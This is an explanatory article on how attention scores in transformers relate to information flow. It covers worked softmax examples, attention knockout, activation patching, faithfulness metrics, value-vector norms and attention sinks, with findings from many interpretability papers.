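# Attention scores and token propagation probability as explanations of information flow in transformers

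## What is an attention score, and what counts as information flow?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Most of the arithmetic inside a layer happens separately at each position, but in the attention step, the vector at one position takes in content from other positions. For every pair of positions, attention produces a number between 0 and 1, called the attention score. These scores are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, and people often read them as a record of which tokens influenced which. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) calls this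 the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions and explains why it goes wrong.

### One attention head, with numbers

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built the first transformer for machine translation:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An attention head carries out this calculation. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query comes from the position receiving content, and the keys and values come from the positions that may supply it. *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in each query or key.

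Take the input "the cat slept" and follow the third position, with invented numbers. Suppose the query at "slept" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Source token | Key | Query · key | Attention logit | Exponential | Attention score | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| slept | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

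The head multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each sum by √4 = 2 to get that key's attention logit. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total (11.11) to get the attention scores. Here, "slept" attends to "cat" with a score of 0.67. Next, the head multiplies each value vector by its score and adds the results to get (0.58, 1.82). Finally, another learned matrix, the output projection, maps this short vector to one as long as the model's main vectors. In the original transformer, each head's vectors had 64 numbers and the main vectors had 512.

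Dividing by √*d<sub>k</sub>* keeps the logits from growing with the dimension of the vectors, *d<sub>k</sub>*. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d<sub>k</sub>*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for the model to learn well.

The attention scores for one query always add up to 1, so each score is a share of the total, and a head must distribute the full total even when no token has useful information for it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that heads sometimes attend by default to a token with a small value vector, an early report of what researchers now call an attention sink. The scores depend only on the queries and keys, not on the value vectors or the output projection.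 In the example, "cat" would receive 0.67 whether its value vector were (0, 2), (0, 200) or (0, 0).

### The rest of the layer

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and scores. The encoder of the original transformer (the half that processes the source sentence) had six layers of eight heads, so each ordered pair of positions had 48 scores. Anyone who reports a single attention score between two tokens has either picked a head and a layer or averaged over them.

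What the heads produce does not replace the vector at a position. The layer adds it on. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. With α for the attention score, *v* for the value vector and *W<sub>O</sub>* for a head's output projection, the attention step at position *i* is

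$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,W_O^{h}\,v^{h}_{j}$$

where *h* runs over heads and *j* over source positions. The first term on the right carries no attention score at all. A position keeps its old content even when every head there attends elsewhere, and a map of attention scores leaves this route out.

The feed-forward block comes next. It applies two matrix multiplications, with a simple non-linear function between them, to each position separately. It moves no information between positions, but it can amplify, change or cancel what attention has just brought in. Elhage and colleagues estimate that these blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard size, so the weight of any one contribution depends on what else the vector contains. The original design applies it after each attention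 and feed-forward step, while many later designs apply it before.

Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones. The mask sets the logit for every later position to minus infinity before softmax, so the score becomes zero. In "the cat slept", the first position can attend only to itself, with a score of 1, while "cat" divides its attention between two positions. Every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. Abnar and Zuidema point out that this biases attention towards early tokens, whatever they contain.

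### From words to mixtures

In the first layer, a score between positions 3 and 2 is a score between "slept" and "cat". After that layer, position 2 holds information from "cat" plus whatever its heads added from "the". If position 3 attends to position 2 in the second layer, it also receives some information from "the", even if its own score for position 1 is nearly zero.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used 408 sentences to measure how much information from different tokens mixes in BERT, a twelve-layer language model without a causal mask. For each vector inside the model, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token, which measures how strongly the vector responds to a small change in that token. They then expressed each gradient's size as a share of the total for that vector. The input token at the vector's own position had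 a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer six and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share in 30% of cases.

The same paper also reports that tokens stay recognizable. A learned linear map, followed by a search for the closest match among the tokens of the same sentence, recovered 93% of them from the last layer. The two findings are compatible because a vector can keep enough information to pick one word out of about sixty even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. Both percentages come from one model, and the 10.7% also depends on a gradient-based measure that is itself an approximation, so I would not apply it to a current language model. A causal mask also affects how tokens mix, since the first position can only contain information from the first token.

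Mixing also affects why a score is high. Elhage and colleagues studied small two-layer transformers that had attention but no feed-forward blocks, and found what they named induction heads. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. An induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The score is high because a head in the first layer has copied information about the first "Ada" into the position of "Lovelace", so the key there matches the query from the second "Ada". The attention map shows a line from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace", which fairly represents what the head copies but doesn't show that the high score depends on the word before "Lovelace".

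### Images and sound as tokens

A multimodal model takes pictures, video or sound along with text. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes the usual design for pictures, which combines a visual encoder, a projector and a large language model. The encoder commonly cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The projector converts these vectors to the width the language model uses, and they enter the sequence alongside the vectors for the instructions and the user's question. Models commonly process sound in a similar way, with short slices of the recording in place of patches, and for video they add the frames one after another.

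From there on, the language model treats all these vectors alike. Each text position has an attention score for every earlier image position, and these scores can be laid over the picture as a map. If the encoder is itself a transformer, image tokens become mixtures even earlier than word tokens do. Each has taken in content from the rest of the picture before the language model's first layer, so a high score on one square of the map does not necessarily mean that the information came from that square. If the picture comes before the question, the causal mask prevents image tokens from taking in anything from the question.

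### Three meanings of "information flows from A to B"

Papers use "information flow from token A to token B" to mean at least three things: that B attends to A, that A's vector makes up part of B's vector, or that changing A changes B or the model's output.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, treats each entry of the attention matrix as the proportion of information that one token retrieves from another. Each entry is a proportion of the weights in one head's sum, but treating it as a proportion of information assumes that every value vector carries the same amount of information and that the output projection preserves all of it.

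Finding what A adds to B's vector requires looking at the terms of the sum. "Cat" contributes 0.67 × (0, 2), or about (0, 1.33), and "slept" contributes about (0.49, 0.49). An output projection that discarded the second number would remove everything "cat" contributed, even though "cat" has the highest score. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) uses a measure called attention contribution to follow content from the image tokens to the part of the question that refers to the picture, and from there to the final position. It also uses causal tracing, an intervention method, to find the layers from which the model retrieves the information.

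A vector can contain content that later layers don't use. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that layers write features into narrow subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. A later layer cannot use anything outside the directions it reads. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) study theoretically which input tokens can be recovered from a position's vector after each layer. In small transformers, training made the token with the highest attention score in a head much easier to recover, reducing the error to 8% of its earlier value in the best case. They also proved that precisely retrieving any lower-scoring token requires a number of feed-forward parameters that grows exponentially with sequence length. Language models usually don't need such high precision, so the proof doesn't make lower-ranked tokens irrelevant, but it does show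 that a token's share in the sum is different from the usable information it contributes.

Testing the remaining meaning requires an experiment. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer, without a causal mask, to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets …" should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the right answer. They then compared this ranking with the attention scores at the position the model uses to predict the answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, where each position still represents a single token. It fell to 0.10 in the second layer and −0.11 in the third, and had recovered only to 0.29 by the sixth. The correlation also varied widely between sentences, with a standard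 deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5 from the second layer on, so for a given sentence the scores in these deeper layers might correlate strongly with influence or even correlate negatively.

A change to A can also affect B by a route that neither of the other meanings covers. Deleting "the" from the worked example raises the scores for "cat" and "slept" to 0.73 and 0.27, because softmax then divides by a smaller total. The head's result changes from (0.58, 1.82) to (0.54, 2.00). The second number changes even though the value vector of "the" has a zero there.

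Researchers generally judge a measure of information flow by whether changing a token changes the model's output, because saying that a model gave its answer because of a certain token is a claim about what would have happened with a different one. Yu and colleagues use this standard in their theory, where an input token is relevant to a task if the correct answer has a non-zero derivative with respect to it. Attention scores alone cannot settle such a claim, since they are not always unique. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a sequence has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of attention scores give exactly the same output.

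Some measures combine more than one meaning of information flow. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025), for example, multiplies each attention score by its gradient and calls the product information flow. Because papers define the term differently, two of them can plot "information flow" through the same layers of the same model and show different quantities.

Another candidate is token propagation probability, which *Intervening Anchor Token* (Tang, Huang et al., 2025) proposes as a measure of how likely a token is to pass its information on to other tokens. The paper studies why multimodal models describe objects that are not in the picture. It adapts the measure from *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024), which defined it to study how transformers learn and noted that it differs slightly from a token's contribution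 to the output. It is an open question whether token propagation probability shows which tokens pass information on better than an attention score, which describes only one head in one layer. Researchers can test this by changing tokens and checking which measure predicted the result.

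## How can one test whether one token influenced another?

The most direct test is to change the token and run the model again. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Suppose deleting "Beats" lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.6 to 0.1 (invented figures). Then "Beats" influenced the answer, and the drop of 0.5 is its leave-one-out effect. Testing every token this way takes one extra run per token.

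Deleting a token moves every later token one place forward and can leave a different question ("Music is owned by"). Abnar and Zuidema's "unknown" token keeps the positions intact, but a model may respond to how unusual that token is as well as to the missing word. Swapping in another ordinary word avoids this problem, but the result then depends on both words. In "the key to the cabinets …", replacing "key" with "keys" makes the verb plural, while replacing it with "door" leaves the verb singular, so the first swap shows that the token has a large influence and the second shows almost none.

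Tests on the input cover every route from a token to the output at once, so they don't show which layers or positions the content moved through. Finding that out requires intervening inside the model.

### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). To stop position *r* from attending to position *c* in a given layer, they add minus infinity to that pair's attention logit in every head. This makes the attention score zero after softmax, which is also how the causal mask blocks attention to later positions. They then measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls.

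One can also set the attention score to zero after softmax, instead of setting the logit to minus infinity before it. Both methods remove the blocked token's contribution, but only setting the logit to minus infinity increases the other tokens' scores. For example, if three tokens have scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is blocked this way, softmax rescales the other two to about 0.67 and 0.33 so that they sum to 1. Zeroing the first score after softmax leaves them at 0.2 and 0.1.

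| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A's logit set to minus infinity | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| A's score set to zero | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In general, masking before softmax divides every remaining score by 1 − α<sub>b</sub>, where α<sub>b</sub> is the blocked token's score. Write *v<sub>b</sub>* for that token's value vector and *m* for the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their scores. The head's output then changes by

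$$\Delta_{\text{zero}}=-\alpha_b v_b \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{mask}}=\alpha_b\,(m-v_b)$$

Zeroing removes only the token's contribution, while masking also increases the weights on the other tokens, so the effect of masking depends on how the token's value differs from theirs. Suppose the value vectors are single numbers, 6 for B and 3 for C. If A's value is 0, the head's output is 1.5. Zeroing A leaves it at 1.5, while masking A raises it to 5. If A's value is 5, the output starts at 5, and masking A changes nothing while zeroing A cuts it to 1.5. Whether a token looks irrelevant or decisive can therefore depend on whether the researcher intervenes before softmax, by masking, or after it, by zeroing.

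The case where A's value is 0 resembles an attention sink. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking and zeroing on the beginning-of-sequence token in a model that controls a robot, and finds that masking disturbed the attention output more on average. The comparison excludes queries that put nearly all their attention on that token, which are about half the queries in layer 1. Masking can also disturb the output less than zeroing does. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) shows that when a researcher drops a group of tokens, rescaling the rest reduces the error if the dropped and kept values have similar averages, and can increase it otherwise. Geva and colleagues write that zeroing values has the same blocking effect as their knockout, which is true of the blocked token's content but not of the rest of the sum.

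Setting the *logit* to zero doesn't block attention to a token. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by turning attention to chosen tokens up or down, points out that a logit of zero still adds *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1 to softmax's total. In "the cat slept", "the" had a logit of zero and still received a score of 0.09.

### Copying a vector from another run

Activation patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is a version of it that doesn't. With "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", the steps are:

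1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Record how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back.

If the probability is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.46 after patching, the copied vector restored half of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the model holds the information that separates the two prompts. Causal tracing is the version of this method that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of some input tokens. According to Geva and colleagues, tracing finds where information is located, while knockout finds where it propagates.

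Patching a whole vector affects every later position that reads it. To test one link, path patching substitutes the copied vector only where one chosen component reads it, while all other components still read the original.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits what a patching experiment can find. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so the vectors that represent the subject as a landmark hardly differ between the runs, and the experiment can't detect them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. It uses one set of prompts that swaps the letter of the right answer and another that swaps its content.

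The size of the measured effect also depends on the output measure. If blocking a token lowers the probability of the answer from 0.999 to 0.990, the probability falls by less than one percentage point, but the odds fall about tenfold, from 999:1 to 99:1. A researcher who used the difference between two answers' output logits would report a clear effect. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and Nanda showing that changing the measure or the way of corrupting the prompt can change a study's conclusion.

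### A knockout study of factual recall

Geva and colleagues applied knockout to prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject and the remaining words express the relation. They used a 48-layer GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J with 6 billion, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. In each run they stopped the last position from attending to the subject, to the other tokens, or to itself, over a window of 9 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. They slid this window through the model.

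Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. The last position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject later. Another test on GPT-2 blocked every subject token except one. The model usually still predicted the answer when the last subject token was left open, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50–100% when that token was blocked. Under the causal mask, the last subject token is the only one in the subject that can attend to the whole name.

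The same study also found that, before the transfer, the vector at the last subject token comes to encode many related words by the upper layers. For the subject "Iron Man", the words "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" rank near the top. Cancelling the early feed-forward blocks at that position reduced the share of such words by about 88%, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30%. So when an upper layer has an attention score between "by" and "Music", the position at "Music" already holds a good deal of information about the company, much of which the feed-forward blocks added.

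These models are old, but later studies extend the result to others. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-2 with Mamba, a family of language models that passes information along the text through a running state instead of attention. One token's influence on another within a Mamba layer can still be written as an entry in a matrix, so the study blocks it by setting that entry to zero. Mamba applies no softmax over the row, so the other entries don't change. On 672 facts that every model completed correctly, blocking the subject in the later-middle layers lowered the probability of the answer in all of the models. The same happened in variants of Llama 3 and Mistral, which are newer transformers.

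The other results varied between models. GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in its very early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in their later layers. The role of the feed-forward blocks also seems to depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward blocks to recall at the last subject token. The late transfer from subject to last position looks like a general pattern, but the way the subject's vector gets its content seems to differ between models.

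Researchers have since applied knockout to image, video and audio tokens as well.

### Two tokens with the same fact

Suppose a prompt says "Ana lives in Lima" in one sentence and "Ana's home in Lima" in another, and the model answers "Lima" with a probability of 0.9 if it can attend to either mention and 0.1 if it can attend to neither. Blocking either mention alone leaves the probability at 0.9. Testing the mentions one at a time therefore makes both seem irrelevant, even though blocking both lowers the probability to 0.1. When a model needs two tokens together, blocking either one removes the whole effect, so the two measured effects add up to more than the effect of blocking both.

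A null result therefore shows only that the model can do without a token, which may still have contributed to the answer. Blocking tokens in groups helps if the researcher can guess the groups. *AtMan* found that the information for one concept is scattered over several tokens, so it suppresses tokens with similar vectors together. Testing every group is impractical because a prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets. The same problem applies to links inside the model, where most methods for finding the important connections still change one at a time, according to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025).

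### A model outside its usual conditions

A large drop in probability can also mislead. The model was never trained with blocked attention, so the drop may mean that it lost the information or that the intervention disrupted other computations.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first token of a prompt usually does heavy damage, whatever the token is. When they left attention to the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other tokens shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two stages still occurred in the same order, but a good part of the drops originally measured came from blocking the first position, regardless of the words there. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found something similar in a smaller GPT-2 that had to recall lists. Disrupting attention to the first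 token harmed recall of the whole list, while disrupting attention to most other positions harmed recall only of the items nearby.

That paper concludes that the first token has a role in retrieval across the entire context. But at least part of such effects could come from how softmax rescales the remaining scores. If a first token has a score of 0.9, masking it multiplies every other score by ten, and the head then adds a far larger vector to the residual stream than later layers normally receive. Zeroing the score after softmax instead would leave the other scores unchanged and help separate the two explanations.

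Blocking can even improve a model's predictions. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token in Mamba-1 from drawing on itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain why, and the result is hard to interpret as a measurement of how information normally flows.

Patching has a similar problem, because a vector from the clean prompt may not fit the corrupted one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal vectors for some category fill a circle of radius *r* centred on the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. Copying the first number from one and the second from the other produces (*r*, *r*), which is √2 · *r* from the centre and therefore outside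 the model's normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the error. They call it pernicious if the unusual vector activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because the patch may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary runs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily a researcher could miss that an intervention succeeded through a pathway the model does not normally use. They gave four language models extra pathways that stay inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an intervention pushes the model outside its normal range. The distance from a patched vector to the nearest normal one did not identify which successes came through these pathways, and on prompts about pronouns it did worse than chance. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions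 relied on units outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on one grammar task, using a method that searches for directions that flip the answer and excludes those that normally carry it.

So the danger is real but looks rare for ordinary patching in the older models. However, the check is unreliable when every unit stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal. The figures also don't apply to blocked attention, because all of these interventions replace vectors.

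Control experiments are an easier safeguard. To test whether a model updates its beliefs in a particular way, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) blocks the attention that this way of updating would not need. As a control, it blocks the same number of tokens at random. Accuracy then falls to 28–38%, which the paper takes as confirmation that its chosen masks followed the relevant routes. For patching, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the equivalent control of checking that copying unrelated vectors does not restore the answer.

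### Why studies block windows of layers

Knockout in a single layer leaves other routes open. The last position may still attend to the subject one layer earlier or later. Information can also pass through other positions. For example, "is" can attend to "Music" in layer 10, and "by" can then attend to "is" in layer 11. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and block several layers at once because of it. Blocking a window of layers closes the direct route in all of them, but information can still pass through other positions, even if the window covers the whole model.

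They tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The two stages appeared at nearly every size, and the drops grew with the window. The exception was in GPT-2, where blocking attention to the relation one layer at a time produced no significant change. Testing only single layers would have led to the mistaken conclusion that the last position does not need to attend to the relation.

Very wide windows can exaggerate the effect of knockout. Endy and colleagues used 9-layer windows throughout their main experiments. These windows cover 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models, and knockout seemed to harm those models much more than the larger ones. With narrower windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones. A wide window also makes it harder to locate the effect, since a drop could come from any layer inside it.

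A figure like "60%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many layers the window covers. Geva and colleagues' windows cover about 19% of the layers in GPT-2 and 18% in GPT-J. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which repeats the experiment in several languages, also uses windows of about a fifth of the layers, and finds the large drops in layers 10–20 for both English and non-English prompts. The layers where the drop peaks vary less than the size of the drop.

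### Scoring an explanation

Interventions are slow, but researchers also use them to check explanations that are faster to compute, such as attention scores. These explanations assign each token a number, and a faithfulness score measures how well the numbers match what happens when the input changes.

Leave-one-out correlation uses the effect from the start of this section. For an input *x* and an answer *y*, the effect of token *i* is

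$$\text{LOO}_i = p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x \text{ without } i)$$

The researcher measures the effect of removing each token and correlates these effects with the explanation's numbers, usually by rank. Abnar and Zuidema used this kind of correlation but replaced tokens instead of removing them. Using this score means assuming that removing a token only takes away its content, and that effects measured one at a time capture its influence. Signs are also a problem, because a token that makes the answer less likely has a negative effect, and attention scores can't be negative.

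Deletion removes tokens cumulatively, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the probability of the answer after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose the probability starts at 0.8 and removing tokens in the order A, B, C, D lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area, as a share of the width, is 0.26. The reverse order might give 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of 0.64. Deletion uses only the order of the tokens, so an explanation that gives A 99% of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 30%, if both rank the tokens in the same order. Deletion also assumes that the model still responds sensibly to partly deleted text, but a low probability may only mean that the text has stopped making sense.

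The two scores can disagree about the same explanation. If we label the two mentions in the Lima example A and B and add an irrelevant token C, every leave-one-out effect is zero, so the correlation is undefined and a correct explanation gets no credit. The correct explanation does score well on deletion, because removing A and B first lowers the probability to 0.1 in two steps, while a ranking that puts C second takes three.

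Some researchers avoid interventions by building prompts with a known answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They measured the hit ratio, which is the share of an explanation's total score that falls on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. They tested seven explanation methods, mostly on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model. Even at the shortest length, over half of the total score fell on irrelevant text. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods gave every token a nearly equal share.

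The hit ratio assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. But that text still takes a share of attention, and deleting it would rescale all the other scores, just as deleting "the" did in "the cat slept". Some of what the hit ratio counts as error could therefore be real influence. Comparing the answer's probability with and without the unrelated text would show how much.

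## Why can a token receive strong attention and pass on little?

A token's contribution through a head is its attention score times its value vector, after the output projection. If one token has a score of 0.9 and a projected vector of length 0.05, it adds a vector of length 0.045. A second token with a score of 0.1 and a projected vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, more than four times as long, so ranking the two tokens by score reverses their order by contribution.

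Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert \qquad\text{with}\qquad f(x_j)=W_O\,v_j$$

Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the length of *f*(*x*) in a typical BERT head varied by about 22% around its average. That rarely matters when one attention score is ten times another. But in the head with the most variation, the length ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

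The largest discrepancies came from a few kinds of token. BERT's input contains a separator marker after each paragraph, and earlier studies had found very high scores on it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the higher the score on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separator contributed little. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while word frequency had almost no relation to the scores (0.06).

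The same paper tested the measure on a task with known answers, matching German words to their English translations inside a translation model. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8 with attention scores alone to 25.0 with the full product. Averaged over all layers, it fell only from 68.5 to 60.4. Including the value vectors reduced errors but did not make the measure reliable in every layer.

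Length also doesn't capture direction, so two long contributions can nearly cancel. If one token adds (3, 0) and another adds (−3, 0.1), together they add only (0, 0.1). Later methods follow such contributions through several layers, where cancellation becomes harder to track.

### Heads with nothing to fetch

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives attention weight when nothing in the text is relevant to a head. The head still has to distribute this weight because softmax makes its weights sum to one. In models that generate text, most of this weight usually goes to the first token.

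In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention score is above 0.3. On ordinary text, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink. On random tokens 91% still do, so the meaning of the first token can hardly be the reason. The figure drops to zero if the input repeats one token throughout, because all positions then have identical vectors.

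In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than other tokens' vectors, but its keys and values are much shorter. Its attention logits are still high because its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries. A head can therefore give the first token a high score and still receive very little from it, because its values are so short.

If the sink's value vector is close to zero, its score works as a volume control for the rest of the head. Write *s* for the sink's score and *m* for the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their scores. The head's output is then

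$$s\,v_{\text{sink}}+(1-s)\,m\;\approx\;(1-s)\,m$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes 1 − *s* as an implicit gate, where *s* is the attention weight on the sink. At *s* = 0.95, the head adds only a twentieth of what it would add without the sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows a head in Gemma 7B that behaves like this. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. Of the tokens plotted, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest.

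A training experiment by Gu and colleagues gives more direct evidence that sinks collect weight without passing on content, and that models put spare weight where it affects the output least. They gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. After training, the sink had moved from the first token to this key in 73% of heads, and the model predicted text as well as before. They then trained models in which the extra key had a long value vector. With the longest vector of one type, only 1.5% of heads used the key as a sink, and 26% used the first token again.

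Several changes to the architecture let a head reduce its output without a sink. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which computes each score separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a version of softmax that adds 1 to its denominator, so the scores can add up to less than 1.

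| Change | What the study measured | Standard softmax | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sigmoid scores (Gu and colleagues) | Heads with a sink on the first token | 45.1% | 2.5% |
| Gate on each head's output (Qiu and colleagues) | Average attention on the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Adding 1 to softmax's total (survey) | Attention on the first token | 65% | 3.3% |

The billion-parameter sigmoid model predicted text slightly worse than its softmax counterpart, with a loss of 3.10 against 3.07. Gating, by contrast, improved predictions in nearly all the settings that Qiu and colleagues compared.

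Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves a link between softmax and strong attention to the first token for one artificial task. Each sequence contains a trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and everywhere else it must output zero. If the head puts noticeable weight on content tokens at an ordinary position, it has to shrink their value vectors to almost nothing to output zero, and then it can't recover their average at the trigger. A single-layer model can therefore achieve a very small error only by putting nearly all the weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. For a model with several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must do this at some position. Attention that doesn't force the scores to add up to 1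 can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

The proof covers attention-only models on a task that requires an output of almost exactly zero. For real heads, a small output can be enough, so the proof explains why softmax favours sinks but doesn't predict how many a language model will have.

### When sinks form

Sinks appear during training. In a model with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues found that they emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They didn't appear when the training data was too limited. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined larger models. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appeared in the middle and later layers after about 2.1% of training. In OLMoE, they appeared in the middle layers after about 0.4%, but layer 2 had none until nearly halfway through training.

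Layers acquire sinks during training in a different order from the one in which a trained model uses them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in the trained Llama-2-7B, the first token receives little attention in the initial layers, but this attention jumps suddenly around layer 2, as does the length of the token's vector.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three components: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on position information, and structure in the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But other models that lack at least one of these components still have sinks, so the mechanism differs between models.

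Attention sinks also form on tokens other than the first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that arise in the middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks on language tags and punctuation in a multilingual translation model, and *Mind the Spike* (2026) studies sinks on image tokens.

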